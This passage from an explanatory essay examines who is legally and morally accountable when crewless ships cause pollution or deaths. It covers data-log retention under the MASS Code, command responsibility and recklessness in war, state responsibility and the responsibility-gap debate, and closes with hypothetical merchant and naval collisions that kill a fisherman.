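By contrast, a 2001 convention generally makes shipowners liable for spilled fuel without proof of fault, and requires owners of larger ships to insure against it. A spill from an autonomous ship seems to count as pollution under UNCLOS. Friedman doubts this because the definition refers to an act by humans, but it includes indirect acts, and somebody sent the ship to sea with fuel aboard. Treating deaths differently from spills is hard to defend. If a crewless ship runs down a fishing boat and leaks fuel, the owner must pay to clean the beach regardless of fault, but the fisherman's family has to prove fault to be compensated. Governments could remove this difference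 by making owners of crewless ships strictly liable for deaths and injuries, with compulsory insurance.

### What data logs can and can't prove

The jury at the Solong trial watched video of the collision, including thermal footage from a third ship, with sound from the voyage data recorders of the two ships that collided. The judge still had to infer from Motin's behaviour whether he had seen the tanker.

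A crewless ship could provide better evidence on this point. IMO wants ships under the MASS Code to log enough to reconstruct their operations in full, including remote operations and automated decisions, and to keep the data for at least 30 days. Software should also be auditable and traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. If software was the lookout, a good log would show when it detected the other ship, how it classified that ship, which manoeuvres it considered and which software version was running.

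The log is weaker evidence of what a human operator did. It may show when an alert appeared on a screen, but not that the operator read it. Investigators also need the logs from both the ship and the centre. If the ship's computer recorded an alert 60 seconds before impact and the centre displayed it 40 seconds later, the operator had only 20 seconds to respond, but anyone who looked only at the ship's log would think the operator had been slow. The two clocks must agree for the comparison to work.

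Thirty days may be too short a retention period for a ship's data. When two large ships collide, people know immediately and someone secures the data. But a cargo ship can run over a small wooden boat without a noticeable shock, and a crewless ship has nobody aboard to hear a shout. If investigators take five weeks to identify the ship, the owner may already have lawfully deleted the data. Keeping a year of compressed tracks, alerts and decisions would cost little compared with the ship.

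Under the Code, the flag state and marine investigators should get the logs on request. The Code makes no such provision for families and other claimants, who would need a court order. They can't rely on the official report instead, because in Britain, for example, courts generally can't use an MAIB report to apportion blame.

Leite Neves da Luz points out that the Code does not decide civil or criminal liability, or to whom the law attributes what software does. A claimant who traces a program to its maker knows whom to ask for payment, but has not established a right to it. He expects the voluntary Code to influence what industry and regulators regard as reasonable. A court could then treat a missing log or an unapproved software change as evidence of negligence, well before the Code becomes mandatory.

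### Command responsibility needs a guilty subordinate

In war, the law can punish commanders for crimes that their forces commit. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also requires weapons reviews, a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior who knew of it, or had information that should have made it clear, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary, and report them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), turns a similar idea into criminal liability. For a military commander, the prosecution has to prove that:

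- forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it for prosecution

The United States has joined neither treaty, though its own law has long recognised command responsibility.

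Command responsibility requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, which software cannot do. A war crime needs a person with a guilty state of mind, and the ICC can try only human beings. If a crewless boat attacks a ferry because its software misidentified the ferry as a landing ship, no subordinate has committed a crime, so the commander has not failed to prevent one. The duty to punish makes no sense either, because although a navy can delete a program, the program has not committed an offence.

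An officer who sends out a crewless boat with certain settings is more like someone who fires a weapon than someone who supervises a platoon, so treating the software as a soldier would not help much in deciding who is responsible. Command responsibility exists because soldiers make their own choices, and a commander who didn't order a massacre may still have been able to stop it.

The doctrine still applies to the people around the machine. If a technician deliberately removes the filter that protects fishing boats, and the commander finds out and does nothing, a person has committed a crime and a superior has tolerated it. Distance might then help the commander's defence. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits he faced as a commander whose troops were in another country.

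### Recklessness and the responsibility of the state

The more promising charge is that the commander was personally reckless in deploying the system. In the earlier example of a search for one enemy warship in busy waters, about 44% of the software's targets would be wrong. An officer who has seen that figure and still approves the area knowingly takes a serious risk with other people's lives, but one who received only the manufacturer's claim of "98% accuracy" may have been careless or badly advised.

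Recklessness isn't enough for a conviction in every court. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and in 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read that word as including recklessness, though not simple negligence. The Rome Statute, which governs the ICC, normally requires intent and knowledge, and the accused must have meant to cause the consequences or known that they would follow in the ordinary course of events. The officer with the 44% figure might be guilty before some courts but not before the ICC. Charges of manslaughter or dereliction of duty under national law can fill part of the gap, provided the officer's own country is willing to prosecute.

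State responsibility avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require a guilty individual. Navies are organs of the state, so the state answers for what they do, and a party to a war must answer for all acts by members of its armed forces. Somebody in those forces armed the vessel and sent it out. Cheema and Sarandinaki point out that people decide to build any crewless ship, give it a purpose, set its limits and launch it. It matters little here whether lawyers call the vessel a warship or a weapon, because a state answers for its weapons too. *From technology to law* treats a sea drone that counts as a weapon as a material asset of the state.

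State responsibility is hard to prove and enforce. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the rule of distinction when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. Victims' families usually depend on their own government to bring a claim, and governments often settle without admitting liability. The United States did so in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed by USS Vincennes in 1988. State responsibility can therefore lead to compensation, but the officers and designers whose choices led to the deaths may face no consequences.

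### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Some philosophers think the problem is more than a lack of rules. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict its behaviour. It may then harm someone even though nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

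Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, and argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. Its programmers may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong target, and they can't control what it learns later. The commander who sends it doesn't choose its targets. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

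Madeleine Clare Elish worried about nearly the opposite outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. The sailors convicted after the McCain collision partly fit her description, because the steering system's design had contributed to their mistakes. Motin doesn't fit it, and the observers in the Baltimore collision could only if somebody had given them a task that nobody can do well for long.

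One reply to Sparrow is that people can be held responsible for deciding to use an unpredictable machine. A farmer who lets a dangerous bull into a field with a footpath is responsible if it attacks someone, even though he couldn't predict whom. This argument works well when the danger was foreseeable, but less well when careful testing would not have found the fault.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which a public authority sets a tolerable failure rate. If a weapon does worse than the standard, somebody designed, tested or used it badly and deserves blame. If it meets a properly set standard, an occasional death may be nobody's fault, but they do not think this makes the weapon wrong to use. The difficulty is that people who might be run down by a crewless ship in someone else's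 trade or war rarely have a say in setting the rate.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for designers to meet, meant to prevent a responsibility gap. **Tracking** requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. **Tracing** requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who properly understood what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

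On this account, a person pressing an approval button is neither sufficient nor always necessary for meaningful human control. A remote officer who approves every recommendation without looking exercises very little control. A ship that reliably keeps clear of anything that might be a person, under limits that an informed master accepted, may be under meaningful human control even while its link is down. The account is more useful to a designer than to a court, because it leaves open how much understanding is enough and what sanction should follow when nobody had it.

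The responsibility gap looks fairly narrow for ships that can sail today. Somebody usually chose a bad setting, ignored a warning or skipped a test, and the hard part is finding out who. Matthias's argument applies most strongly to software that keeps learning at sea. Under the MASS Code, a company should re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations after software changes, which is hard to do if the program changes itself every night. Where everybody behaved reasonably, compensation without blame seems better than looking for somebody to punish.

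### A cargo ship kills a fisherman

The hypothetical cargo ship in the traffic lane had no link between 01:00 and 01:40. Suppose that at 01:25, steering itself at 8 knots, it runs down a small wooden boat without AIS, killing the fisherman, and does not detect the impact. Its thermal camera had picked up something warm 400 metres ahead 97 seconds before the collision. The software estimated a 40% chance that this was a boat, but the designers had set it to turn only at 60% or more.

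| Who | Possible accountability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Discipline or loss of a licence, for neglecting the watch before the link failed | The centre's record of alerts and displays up to 01:00 |
| Master | Manslaughter or loss of a licence, for sailing despite a known danger | Approval of the voyage plan, defect lists, earlier reports of missed boats |
| Owner | Compensation, and in some countries a corporate offence | The risk assessment, wiring plans, maintenance records |
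| Software maker | Compensation for negligence or a defective product | Test results, reasons for the 60% setting, complaints from other ships |
| Flag state | A claim by the fisherman's country, for approving an unsafe ship | The approval file |

The operator has the best defence, because she telephoned the traffic service within two minutes and could do nothing more after that. The master could not have stopped the ship either, so any case against the master has to rest on what the master knew before the ship sailed.

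The owner is much more exposed, because both communication paths shared one power supply, which an ordinary risk assessment should have caught. But the owner may argue that a working link would have made no difference, because the software would not have alerted anyone to an object it had dismissed. The family's lawyers would then challenge the 60% setting, since ignoring a 40% chance of a boat sounds indefensible when a small turn might have avoided it. The maker could reply that waves and birds produce such readings forty times a night, and that constant turning would endanger other ships in the lane. If its tests support that, it has a respectable case, but it would still have to explain why the ship didn't at least slow down or sound its whistle.

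The fisherman may share the fault. Under the Collision Regulations, a fishing vessel must not impede a ship that is following a traffic lane, but that ship must still act to avoid a collision. If a court put 30% of the fault on him and his family's loss was $1 million, the family would receive $700,000. The liability cap would not reduce that amount, because a claim for one death is far below the $9 million limit for a ship of 5,000 tons.

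A criminal case would also depend on where the collision happened. If it was on the high seas, Article 97 of UNCLOS allows only the flag state or the accused person's own country to prosecute the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". The fisherman's country could not then try a foreign master for the death. A programmer is probably not in the service of the ship, so Article 97 might protect the programmer less than the master.

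### A naval vessel kills him instead

Now suppose the vessel is a crewless naval craft in peacetime. A lieutenant commands the division that runs it, and the staff of a destroyer squadron sets its tasks. The division had reported salt on the thermal camera that afternoon, and the staff had told it to carry on.

The Navy could charge the lieutenant with dereliction of duty or with negligently hazarding a vessel. The lieutenant's defence would be the message about the salt and the staff's reply. If those records survive, the officer who insisted on continuing may have more to answer for, despite the lieutenant's "absolute" responsibility. The lieutenant's defence would be much weaker if the exchange took place by telephone and left no record.

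The family would have fewer ways to get compensation. They could have a merchant ship seized as security for their claim, but sovereign immunity protects a naval vessel from seizure. The 1910 convention doesn't cover warships. In the United States, the Public Vessels Act allows people to sue the government for damage by its vessels, but foreigners can use it only if their own country would allow Americans to bring a similar claim. The software maker may also avoid liability. American courts protect a military contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

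In wartime the vessel might fire at the boat instead of running into it, because the software mislabels the boat as an enemy attack craft during the outage. That error alone wouldn't make the officer who approved the area guilty of a war crime. A prosecutor would need to show what the officer knew about fishing traffic, error rates and earlier mistakes, and that the officer accepted the risk. The weapons reviewers would have to explain whether they tested the software on small wooden boats. The state could owe reparation even if the officer and the reviewers could all justify their decisions.

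Nearly all of this evidence belongs to the navy. The MASS Code's 30-day rule doesn't cover warships, and the navy can classify whatever it keeps, as it did with parts of the Gettysburg report. The copy of the log ashore also stops when the link drops, so the only record of what the software detected and decided in the following minutes is aboard the vessel. If the vessel sinks or an enemy captures it, investigators may never learn why it fired.
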